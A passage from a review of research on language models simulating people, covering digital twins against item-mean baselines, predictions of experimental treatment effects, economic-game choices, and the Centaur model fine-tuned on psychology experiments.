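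Ahn and colleagues compared models with the item-mean baseline in four datasets. The first was Twin-2K-500, and the second came from new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with the same pool of people. The third was GPT-3's predictions for four questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. A model trained on 170 of these experiments predicted answers in the other 40.

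| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates (fine-tuned) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row. The baseline scored higher in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

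The highest de-meaned R² was in ANES, and it came mostly from two of the four questions. GPT-3's predictions accounted for 21% of the variance in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but only 0.05% in their patriotism. This is probably because party and ideology predict each other well in the US.

Even a de-meaned R² of 4.4% reflects real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions among participants within each new study, the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 repetitions.

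The models still missed most of what they could have predicted. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the variance in people's general tendency, but only about a tenth of the variance in the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same items, which the model didn't have, recovered 58% of it. That is close to the most a single earlier answer can recover, because the earlier answer contains noise too: 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5) is 59%. (The 37.5 is the part of the noise that is specific to each answer.)

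Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so nobody can measure the stable signal directly from their data. Ahn and colleagues assumed that it makes up 61.2% of the variance, as in Twin-2K-500, and estimated that GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If people answered the new questions much less consistently, so that only 40% of the variance were stable, the same calculation would give about 16%, which still means that the model missed most of the signal.

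### Why the average wins

The models have some information about individuals, but they lose to a baseline that has none, partly because they misjudge the item means. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's mean prediction for an item missed the actual mean by 8.6 points on average. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini's missed by 11.5 points.

The other reason is that their predictions differ too much from person to person, given how little the models can tell about people. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and actual deviations, and let k be the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the human answers. If the item means are right, then

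average squared error ÷ variance of human answers = 1 + k² − 2kr

The item-mean baseline has no spread, so k is 0 and the result is 1. A model does better only if k is less than 2r, and it does best when k equals r.

GPT-4.1's correlation in the new studies was about 0.24 after subtracting its own item means from its predictions. The spread of its predictions was typically 0.63 of the human spread (k). The formula then gives about 1.10, so by this rough calculation GPT-4.1 would do worse than the baseline even with perfect item means. Shrinking its predictions toward the item mean until k was 0.24 would lower the result to 0.94, slightly better than the baseline.

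So a model that predicts less accurately than the item mean may still contain useful information about a person. Researchers with some human answers could use them to correct the model's averages and shrink its predictions. But the gain over the item mean would be small, because the correlation is low.

### Two verdicts on the same twins

The decomposition also explains why two teams reached opposite conclusions about digital twins of the same people. Toubia and colleagues' twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as the people's own retest answers did, while Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of only 0.197 with people's answers to new questions.

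The twins were about equally good at telling people apart in both studies, with a de-meaned R² of 5.3% in the first and 4.4% in the second, but the studies scored them differently. Giving everyone the same prediction near the item mean yields high accuracy but earns no credit on a correlation across people.

Slight knowledge of a person also barely improves accuracy. In Twin-2K-500, people's answers have a standard deviation of about 26 points around the item means. A perfectly scaled predictor that explained 5.3% of that variance would have a typical error of 25.3 points (26 × √(1 − 0.053)), less than one point better than predicting the item mean for everyone.

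A correlation across one person's answers has the same weakness as accuracy. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with each participant's answers at 0.35 on average, while the other participants' average answers correlated with them at 0.42.

### Questions nobody has answered yet

To predict a person's answer to a question, the item-mean baseline needs other people's answers to the same question. A company that wants to know how one customer will react to an unreleased product doesn't have those answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used the earlier answers of people in a Dutch survey panel to predict their later ones. Ahn and colleagues note that it left out such baselines because they rely on the answers to be predicted.

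This is a good objection if the question is whether a model is useful, but it does much less to defend the claim that a model's accuracy comes from knowing the person, because we can test that claim by comparing the same model with and without a persona, which requires no baseline built from other people's answers. In Peng and colleagues' studies, a full persona added only 1.4 points of accuracy.

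Estimating the average also takes few respondents. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average for a question by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that averaging the answers of about ten people would be roughly as accurate. A small pilot survey could therefore replace the twins for anyone who needs only the average.

Learning how answers vary with people's characteristics takes far more data, and language models have a clearer advantage here. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that many survey questions are new or redesigned, so a statistical model may have no earlier answers to learn from. A language model needs only the question, the response scale and a description of the person.

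Statistical methods usually match or beat language models when they have plenty of answers to learn from. Wei and Zhu used predictions to estimate averages more precisely for 83 outcomes in two US surveys. Statistical models' predictions helped as much as surveying about 7% to 12% more people, and language models' predictions helped less. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The language models at best tied with the table on questions about US social attitudes, and were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table on questions about values in 63 countries.

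A baseline can also lose because it leaves out information the model can use. In the instant-noodle experiment by Moon and colleagues, the baseline that ignored the promotions beat every model at predicting whether people would buy noodles and how many packs they would buy. But the best model, which had information about which brand was on promotion, predicted the share of people choosing each brand with an average error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

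### Richer personas and other models

The obvious remedy for models missing so much about individuals is to give them more information. Ahn and colleagues compared four personas in the new studies, all with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. The last two columns show how much of the variance in people's deviations the model recovered, in percentage points. These values come from separate calculations and don't add up to the de-meaned R².

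| Persona | De-meaned R² | General tendency | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Psychological summary | 2.50% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full survey record | 4.44% | 1.55 | 4.31 |

Using the full record instead of the demographic persona doubled the de-meaned R². Yet with 14 demographic facts, the model recovered nearly three-quarters of the person-by-item signal that it got from more than 500 answers, but none of the general tendency. This fits the idea that part of the person-by-item signal depends on traits such as party and religion, which raise some answers and lower others.

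Changing the model made less difference than changing the persona. With full personas, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and a DeepSeek model 3.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 3.1% at its default temperature and 4.4% at zero, probably because a higher temperature adds random variation unrelated to the person. In Twin-2K-500, the versions without fine-tuning scored between 3.9% and 6.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. These comparisons don't include the leading models of late 2026.

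### Missing information or unused information

A prediction may be wrong because the persona lacks the necessary information, or because the model fails to use the information provided. Better data about people would address the first problem, and better models or prompts would address the second.

Results for different kinds of questions suggest that missing information matters a lot. In one Twin-2K-500 task, people said how much they supported each of ten policies and then estimated the share of the public that supported it. The table shows, in percentage points of variance, the size of the person-by-item signal and how much of it GPT-4.1-mini and people's earlier answers recovered.

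| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model | Recovered by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 items | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views but less than 1% on the other 29 items, even though people's stable differences on those items were almost as large as on policy views. The personas include each person's party, ideology and religion, which help predict policy views but are probably of little use for predicting how someone will respond to a puzzle about gambles or probabilities.

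*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* found a similarly weak signal in 12 experiments from the same dataset, most of them on biased reasoning. After subtracting the average for each experimental condition, the median correlation between twins and people was 0.028.

*Own support* questions still don't prove that the model uses all the information it has. To estimate how much information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues used a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise when there are hundreds of inputs. For each item, they fitted the regression to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the new studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models.

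The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much usable signal as the models extracted. But the regression could learn from hundreds of other people's answers that, say, anxious people tend to avoid a certain gamble, whereas a language model has to infer this from general knowledge. That extra evidence, rather than poor use of the persona, explains some of the difference between their scores.

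Even the regression reached only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling in Twin-2K-500. The information needed to predict the rest may be missing from the records, or the patterns may be too complicated for a linear formula or too subtle to learn from this many people. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Other studies also found that statistical models predict better than language models from the same information. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached correlations of 0.50 to 0.54 with people's answers on three outcomes. None of the four language models did as well with the same detailed profiles. The random forest, like the ridge regression, was trained on other people's answers to the questions.

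The strongest evidence that models can use relevant information comes from the German study, *Synthetic Personalities*. Kinzinger and Hartmann took 911 questions from a long-running household panel and randomly assigned 728 to the personas and 183 to the test, so both covered the same areas of life, such as work, housing, health and migration. Three open models then answered the test questions for 500 people.

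The version of Qwen 3 that answered without reasoning first had an average correlation across people of 0.27 when given only demographics and 0.50 when given all 728 answers. The version that reasoned first reached 0.59 with all the answers. Accuracy was about 65% without any persona and 76% with the full set of answers, a gain of nearly 11 points, compared with 1.4 in Peng and colleagues' studies.

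The study didn't include an item-mean baseline, so we don't know whether the models would have beaten one. Many of the test questions were about facts such as employment or housing, which other facts about a household can largely determine. The panel also includes many refugees and migrants, whose answers to questions about migration presumably differ sharply from everyone else's. Both features make people easier to tell apart than they would be in a study of new attitudes or choices. Still, the correlation of 0.59 shows that models of modest size can use hundreds of a person's answers when those answers are relevant to the question.

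Some of this ability may come from finding a similar question and repeating the person's answer to it. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three models, on two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles, with baselines that used the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. The models mostly did better, but their lead depended on having many of the person's other answers. With fewer of these, the models were less accurate, and in one survey they did no better than the baselines.

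### Matching individuals and matching the distribution

Prompts affect how well models use the information they already have. Huang and Lee gave their models six facts about each respondent and varied how the prompt presented them. Party was highly informative about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, since 70% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in it, compared with 18% of Republicans.

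GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with individual answers rose from about 0.19 to 0.37 in weighted kappa when the prompt put party first and presented the facts as a formal survey record. Most of the gain came from moving party to the front, so the model had evidently been underusing a fact already in the prompt. A standard statistical model trained on other people's answers still did better, at 0.48.

A model's agreement with individuals can improve while its overall distribution of answers gets worse. Averaged over three positions for party in the profile, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa on this question by 0.046, but they also moved its distribution of answers further from the human one and slightly increased the squared error of its predictions. Kappa compares a model's errors with those expected from the averages and spread of the answers, so more varied predictions can raise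 it without being more accurate.

This was an exception in Huang and Lee's results. Of their 24 comparisons of how prompt changes affected the distribution, 17 showed a clear effect. Fifteen were improvements, and the two that made the distribution worse both involved Claude on this question. A follow-up experiment separated the formal prompt's layout from its wording. Presenting the facts as a list improved both Claude's kappa and its distribution, while the formal wording made the distribution worse. So in this case, a different prompt could serve both goals.

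While a model's knowledge of individuals is limited, no prompt can make its predictions both as accurate as possible and as varied as human answers. By the formula above, the most accurate predictions have a spread equal to r times the human spread, but matching the human distribution requires the full spread. At a correlation of 0.24, a model that matched the human spread would have an average squared error about 50% larger than the item-mean baseline's, even with perfect item means. Someone who wants both accurate individual predictions and a realistic population therefore needs one set of predictions that stays close to the item means and another with enough random variation to match the diversity of real answers.

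## How well do models predict behavior in experiments?

Language models can predict which experimental treatments will have large average effects about as well as groups of human forecasters, but the models overestimate how large the effects are. Predicting what one person will do is much harder. When people played games for real money, a model given a two-hour interview with each person still predicted their choices no better than guessing the average choice would have.

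### How simulated people yield a treatment effect

In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups. One group might read an argument for a carbon tax while a control group reads something unrelated, and then everyone rates their support for the tax. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

To simulate an experiment, researchers give a model a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text for one of the conditions and the question, and the model predicts an answer. They repeat this for many respondents in each condition. If the simulated answers average 58 in a condition that includes an argument and 52 in one that doesn't, the predicted effect of the argument is 6 points.

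Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They assembled an archive of 70 experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different version of the archive with 476 effects.

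GPT-4 can't have done well mainly by remembering results from its training, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies. Open-weight models also achieved high correlations.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who guessed the results. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because pooling cancels out many individual errors. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found the same for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

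People and models also seem to make partly different mistakes. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the 2026 study that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone. In a second experiment by Lippert and colleagues, participants forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

### Why effects are easier to predict than people

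Suppose six people take part in an experiment, three in each condition, and a model makes the same prediction for everyone in a condition:

| Person | Condition | Actual answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Control | 20 | 65 |
| Ben | Control | 50 | 65 |
| Chloe | Control | 80 | 65 |
| Dan | Argument | 30 | 75 |
| Eva | Argument | 60 | 75 |
| Finn | Argument | 90 | 75 |

The actual averages are 50 and 60, so the argument raised support by 10 points. The model's averages are 65 and 75, so it predicts the effect exactly. But its predictions for individuals are off by 25 points on average. Its averages are 15 points too high in both conditions, and it predicts the same answer for everyone in each condition, so its predictions don't distinguish Ana from Chloe.

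Averaging the answers within each condition cancels individual deviations, and subtracting one average from the other cancels the 15-point error that both averages share. So the model only has to predict how the argument shifts the average.

In a real experiment, individual deviations don't cancel completely, but their effect on the average shrinks as the groups grow. In Twin-2K-500, people's answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points around the item means. With that spread and 400 people in each condition, chance typically moves each average by 1.3 points (26 ÷ √400) and the difference between them by about 1.8, so an effect of 10 points is easy to detect.

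With two equal groups, the same 10-point effect accounts for only 5² ÷ (5² + 26²), or 3.6%, of the variance in people's answers. A model that always predicted the exact average of each person's condition would have a correlation of only 0.19 with individual answers.

An average effect also doesn't show who responded to the treatment. The argument might have moved everyone by 10 points, or half the people by 20 and the rest not at all. Since each person takes part in only one condition, nobody can observe how Dan would have answered without the argument. Researchers can compare the average effect in different groups, such as older and younger people, but they can't check a model's prediction of the effect on Dan alone.

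### Exaggerated effects

According to Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This kind of error doesn't lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. If three treatments raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

A model only needs to rank messages correctly to help someone choose the most promising one. That ability can also be used for harm. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Even if a model won't write such messages, someone could use it to choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

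The size of an effect matters when planning an experiment, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 390 people per condition. If a model predicts an effect of 0.4, they would recruit about 98 per condition and have less than a 30% chance of detecting the real effect.

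Simulations exaggerated effects even more in five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with their interview participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. With demographic facts alone, the simulated effects were a median of 8.2 times as large as those among real participants. Using interviews and survey answers together lowered this to 4.9 times.

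Part of the exaggeration arises because simulated people are too similar to each other. This makes the standard deviation smaller, which raises Cohen's d even if the difference between the averages is correct. On the General Social Survey questions, answers from the demographic simulations had 70% of the human spread. The same narrowing in the experiments would inflate effects by a factor of only 1.4. Unless the spread was much narrower there, the model must also have overestimated how far the treatments moved the averages. One possible reason is that a model processes every word of a text that many participants skim.

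The simulated effects still correlated 0.92 with the human ones when the model had both interviews and survey answers. But with only five experiments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99, and the median inflation is the figure from a single experiment.

The simulations can be misleading, as in the experiment with the smallest effect. It tested whether people are more willing to harm others who have been dehumanized, and the effect among participants was negligible (d = 0.04). But simulations based on demographics produced a statistically significant positive effect of 0.23, and those based on survey answers produced a significant negative one of −0.16. Statistical significance means little here, because researchers can make almost any difference significant by simulating more people. The simulations that included interviews produced no significant effect, consistent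 with the human result.

### Harder experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

Accuracy is probably lower in megastudies because their treatments are more alike. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a forecaster can gain a lot by knowing that some opinions are easier to change than others. That knowledge doesn't help rank 20 messages meant to change the same behavior. The small differences between such messages are also hard to measure, which lowers the correlation even for a good forecaster. For a campaign choosing between similar messages, accuracy is likely to be closer to the megastudy results than to 0.85.

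Models also have trouble with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An apology might work when the harm was accidental but fail when it was deliberate. *The AI interviewer* summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Some of the missed interactions may have been chance findings in the original studies, because in the simplest design the estimate of an interaction is twice as uncertain as that of a main effect measured with the same number of people.

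Field experiments observe people in ordinary settings, where they may not know they are in a study. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, 2025) reports that predictions varied greatly in quality and that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. *The AI interviewer* gives an accuracy of about 78% over 276 experiments, but this average is a poor guide to any particular experiment because the results vary so much.

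A model's accuracy on past experiments doesn't establish that researchers can trust its simulation of a new one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that researchers have limited guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behavior.

### Individual choices for real money

Park and colleagues had their interview participants make five choices in economic games that could earn them extra money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, who receives more than was sent and decides how much to return. Participants played both roles in the trust game. They also chose how much to put into a shared pot in a public goods game and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

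The team put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of each set of predictions. All the simulations in the table used Claude Opus 5.5, except the two fine-tuned ones, which used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Sample average for each game | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
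| Simulation from a self-written paragraph | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation from survey answers | 0.29 |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Model fine-tuned with demographics | 0.25 |
| Model fine-tuned with interviews and survey answers | 0.24 |
| The person's own retest after two weeks | 0.21 |

The small differences between the five simulations without fine-tuning could be due to chance. Adding more information about a person did not detectably change the error, although the same information had clearly improved predictions of survey answers.

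The simulations do slightly worse when measured by correlation. Those based on interviews or survey answers correlated 0.45 to 0.50 with participants' choices, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for those based on demographics or a self-written paragraph. When participants were retested, their choices correlated 0.90 with their original ones. These correlations were probably calculated across each person's five choices, since the retest correlation across people was only 0.44. If so, they mostly reflect how well a model predicts which games people tend to be generous in.

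The two fine-tuned models had the lowest errors, but they predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. They could still beat the sample average because the single guess that minimizes average absolute error is the median. Suppose 70% of people cooperate (1) and 30% don't (0). Predicting the average, 0.7, for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting the median, 1, gives 0.30. A model can learn the median from other participants' choices without learning anything about the person.

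### More rational than people

Park and colleagues attribute the poor results in the games to what they call hyper-rationality. A rational player here cares only about their own earnings and expects others to do the same. They share nothing in the dictator game. In the trust game, they return nothing as the second player and send nothing as the first, because they expect to get nothing back.

The public goods game has the same logic. Suppose four people each have $10, and every dollar they put in a shared pot is doubled and split equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20, compared with $10 if no one contributes. But a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so each earns more by keeping their money. Real people often contribute something even so.

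The team measured how much closer the average choices were to the earnings-maximizing choice than to people's real behavior. The demographic simulations scored 0.042 and those with interviews and survey answers scored 0.043, compared with 0.013 for the participants. Richer information roughly halved the other seven distortions the team measured, such as exaggerated effects and answers that vary too little, but it didn't reduce this one. Fine-tuning didn't reliably reduce it either, and it replaced excessive selfishness with excessive generosity.

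Correcting this bias would improve the average prediction, but it wouldn't tell a model who is generous, which the interview simulations could barely predict.

The interviews may contain the wrong kind of evidence. People can describe their values at length without revealing what they will do when generosity costs them money and nobody will find out. Park and colleagues cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among relatively selfish people than among others. Two people with similar records of generous behavior can therefore choose differently in an anonymous game. The team suggests asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, or using records of their actual behavior.

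### Predicting one game from others

A person's choices in similar games are more direct evidence. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to build very short personas. Each persona, or type vector, gives a person's level on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. A prompt might describe a player as 2 out of 5 for altruism and 4 out of 5 for risk aversion. The language model plays each game as that person, and the researchers look for the levels that bring its choices closest to the person's own.

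The full dataset has 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the distribution of human choices closely. This suggests that language models don't always have to be too rational when they simulate people. With suitable trait levels, a model can realistically simulate how a population plays, even if it can't infer the right levels from an interview.

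To match individuals, Jackson and colleagues used 1,734 people who had played at least five roles and made 9,269 decisions in total. Each person made just over five decisions on average, while three traits with five levels each give 125 possible types and five traits give 3,125. With so few decisions per person and so many types, a type can fit someone's choices well by chance.

In the more informative test, the researchers withhold one game. They choose the type that best fits a person's choices in the other games, have the model play the withheld game as that type, and compare the result with what the person did. They report that, for almost all participants, the predictions did well compared with those of machine-learning models that predict a person's choice in one game from their choices in the others. Those models had learned from other people's choices in the withheld game. The type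 vectors didn't require that data, so the method could work for a game that nobody has played.

How much this shows about individuals depends on how much better the machine-learning models do than predicting the average choice for everyone. There may be little room to do better, given how inconsistent people were in the games that Park and colleagues used.

A persona can match a person's choices even if its traits aren't that person's real motives. Jackson and colleagues caution that the language model is a black box, so a persona labeled "risk-averse" may fit someone who plays cautiously for another reason. The choice of labels seems to affect accuracy, since the five economic traits fit people's choices better than the five main personality traits did.

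## What does training on human behavioral data add?

Training a language model on people's recorded answers helps most when the test uses the same questions. The model can then predict new people's answers better than stronger models without such training. Some of the gain carries over to variations on familiar experiments. For entirely new studies, there is little evidence that this training improves predictions about individuals, and it made them worse in two tests with digital twins.

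The difference comes from what a model can reuse from its training data. If only the people are new, it can reuse what it learned about each question, such as how people usually answer it and how religious people answer it differently. If the question is new, the model has to rely on similar questions from training. If the whole study is new, the topic, task and answer scale may all be unfamiliar.

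### How experiments become training data

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making.

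The team rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each document covers one participant's whole session, from the instructions through every trial in order. In an experiment on learning categories, for example, the text describes how the participant sees a small white triangle, presses R and learns that R was correct.

During training, the model reads these documents and predicts what comes next, but the loss includes only its predictions of the participant's choices. As with reward models, the loss is calculated from the probability the model gave each choice. Training keeps Llama's original weights fixed and adjusts only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It took about five days on a single processor.

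### New people in familiar experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its average loss on the held-out participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while Llama assigned about 56%.

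Specialist cognitive models scored 0.56, or about 57%. Each is a formula that psychologists wrote for one kind of task, such as a rule that raises an option's value whenever choosing it brings a reward. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

When Centaur predicted a held-out participant's choice, its prompt contained all of that person's earlier choices in the same session. Suppose Ana and Ben both play two slot machines. Ana stays with whichever machine paid out last, while Ben keeps trying both. After 20 rounds, a model can use their past choices alone to predict different choices for them in round 21. Centaur's task is therefore closer to predicting a known rater's next rating than to predicting a stranger's survey answers.

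The specialist models had less opportunity than Centaur to adapt to each person. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, so a model of learning used the same learning speed for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately and test them on that person's remaining choices. This difference may explain part of Centaur's lead. The published comparison doesn't show how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from adapting to a person's habits and how much from general patterns in how people play the game.

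### How much Centaur relies on earlier choices

People's choices often follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row may be likely to press it again. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur still beat specialist models when the prompt contained no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the participant's earlier choices.

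Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this objection more broadly. They fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt to see which ones eight of the models needed. For each of 27 experiments, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained:

retention = (loss from guessing − loss with the reduced prompt) ÷ (loss from guessing − loss with the full prompt)

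| What the prompt contained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the full instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and what happened | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

The last two prompts also listed the possible responses. A negative value means a model did worse than random guessing. Replacing "a small white triangle" with "a shape", or a number of points with "some points", accounted for about three-quarters of the total loss in accuracy. These models use what participants saw and what happened after each choice.

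But the result doesn't show that earlier choices contain little information, because the reduced prompts are unlike anything in the training data and a model can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar text. A model trained on choices alone might do much better. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur itself. Their average is also compatible with the earlier finding, since choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks the earlier critique examined.

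A second test by Oh and Gobet changed only the order of earlier trials. Shuffling them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent of the others. It did change the predictions, as it should, in an experiment where people chose between sums of money available at different times and each offer depended on their previous answer.

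### Altered tasks

Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments that differed somewhat from those in Psych-101. The table shows its average loss, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine game with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
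| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story used magic carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure on other planets, but the choices worked the same way. The third row comes from a game with three options. Psych-101 had similar games with two options and others with more than three. The logical reasoning questions differed more from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left that subject out. Losses in different rows aren't directly comparable, since a choice among more options is harder to predict.

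Centaur's lead over its untuned base was about as large in these tests as in familiar experiments, which is good evidence that it learned more than the wording of particular tasks. The comparison with specialist models is weaker evidence, because those models reused parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. On the three-machine game, the specialist model's loss was 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 for random guessing, which suggests that the reused parameters fitted badly. Centaur could also adapt during the new task, since its prompt included each person's earlier choices.

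Describing a task's structure to a model may work nearly as well as training it on human behavior. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of the structure of the task behind the magic-carpet experiment, without fine-tuning them on it. Some of the models fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur did, and the differences were not always statistically significant. For this task, much of the benefit of training may come from learning how the task works.

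### Playing without a human record

Predicting someone's next choice from their real history is easier than simulating a whole session. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the second does after that. The person plays the first machine for 55 rounds, then the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if the same rule simulates the whole session, it never switches machines.

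Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a game like this, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In some of the 32 runs, it kept choosing the first machine after the payouts had reversed, and in others it moved between the machines almost at random. The untuned Llama model predicted choices in this game less accurately, but it switched in a more human way when its own choices were fed back. The comparison choices came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, though experiments with human participants have found the same kind of switch.

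In another game, the horizon task, Centaur came close to people's average score but did not reproduce some patterns in their choices. Players choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on this task without a human record, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. But people choose the better machine at different rates in the two conditions, and more often as the six choices go on. Namazova and colleagues found neither pattern in Centaur.

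Centaur did worse still on a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101. Players must discover a hidden rule, such as sorting by color, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by staying with an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. The specialist model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at generating realistic choices.

Critics also complained, according to *Science* (2025), that Centaur recalls more digits than a human could and has superhuman reaction times. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The memory result is unsurprising, since a language model can look back at the digits in its prompt, while a person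 has to hold them in mind.

Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur could help predict human reaction times. People take longer over difficult choices, so the researchers used the model's uncertainty about each choice to estimate how long a person would take. This is compatible with the critics' result, because Centaur's uncertainty can help predict human reaction times even if the reaction times it generates are unrealistic.

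### Prediction without explanation

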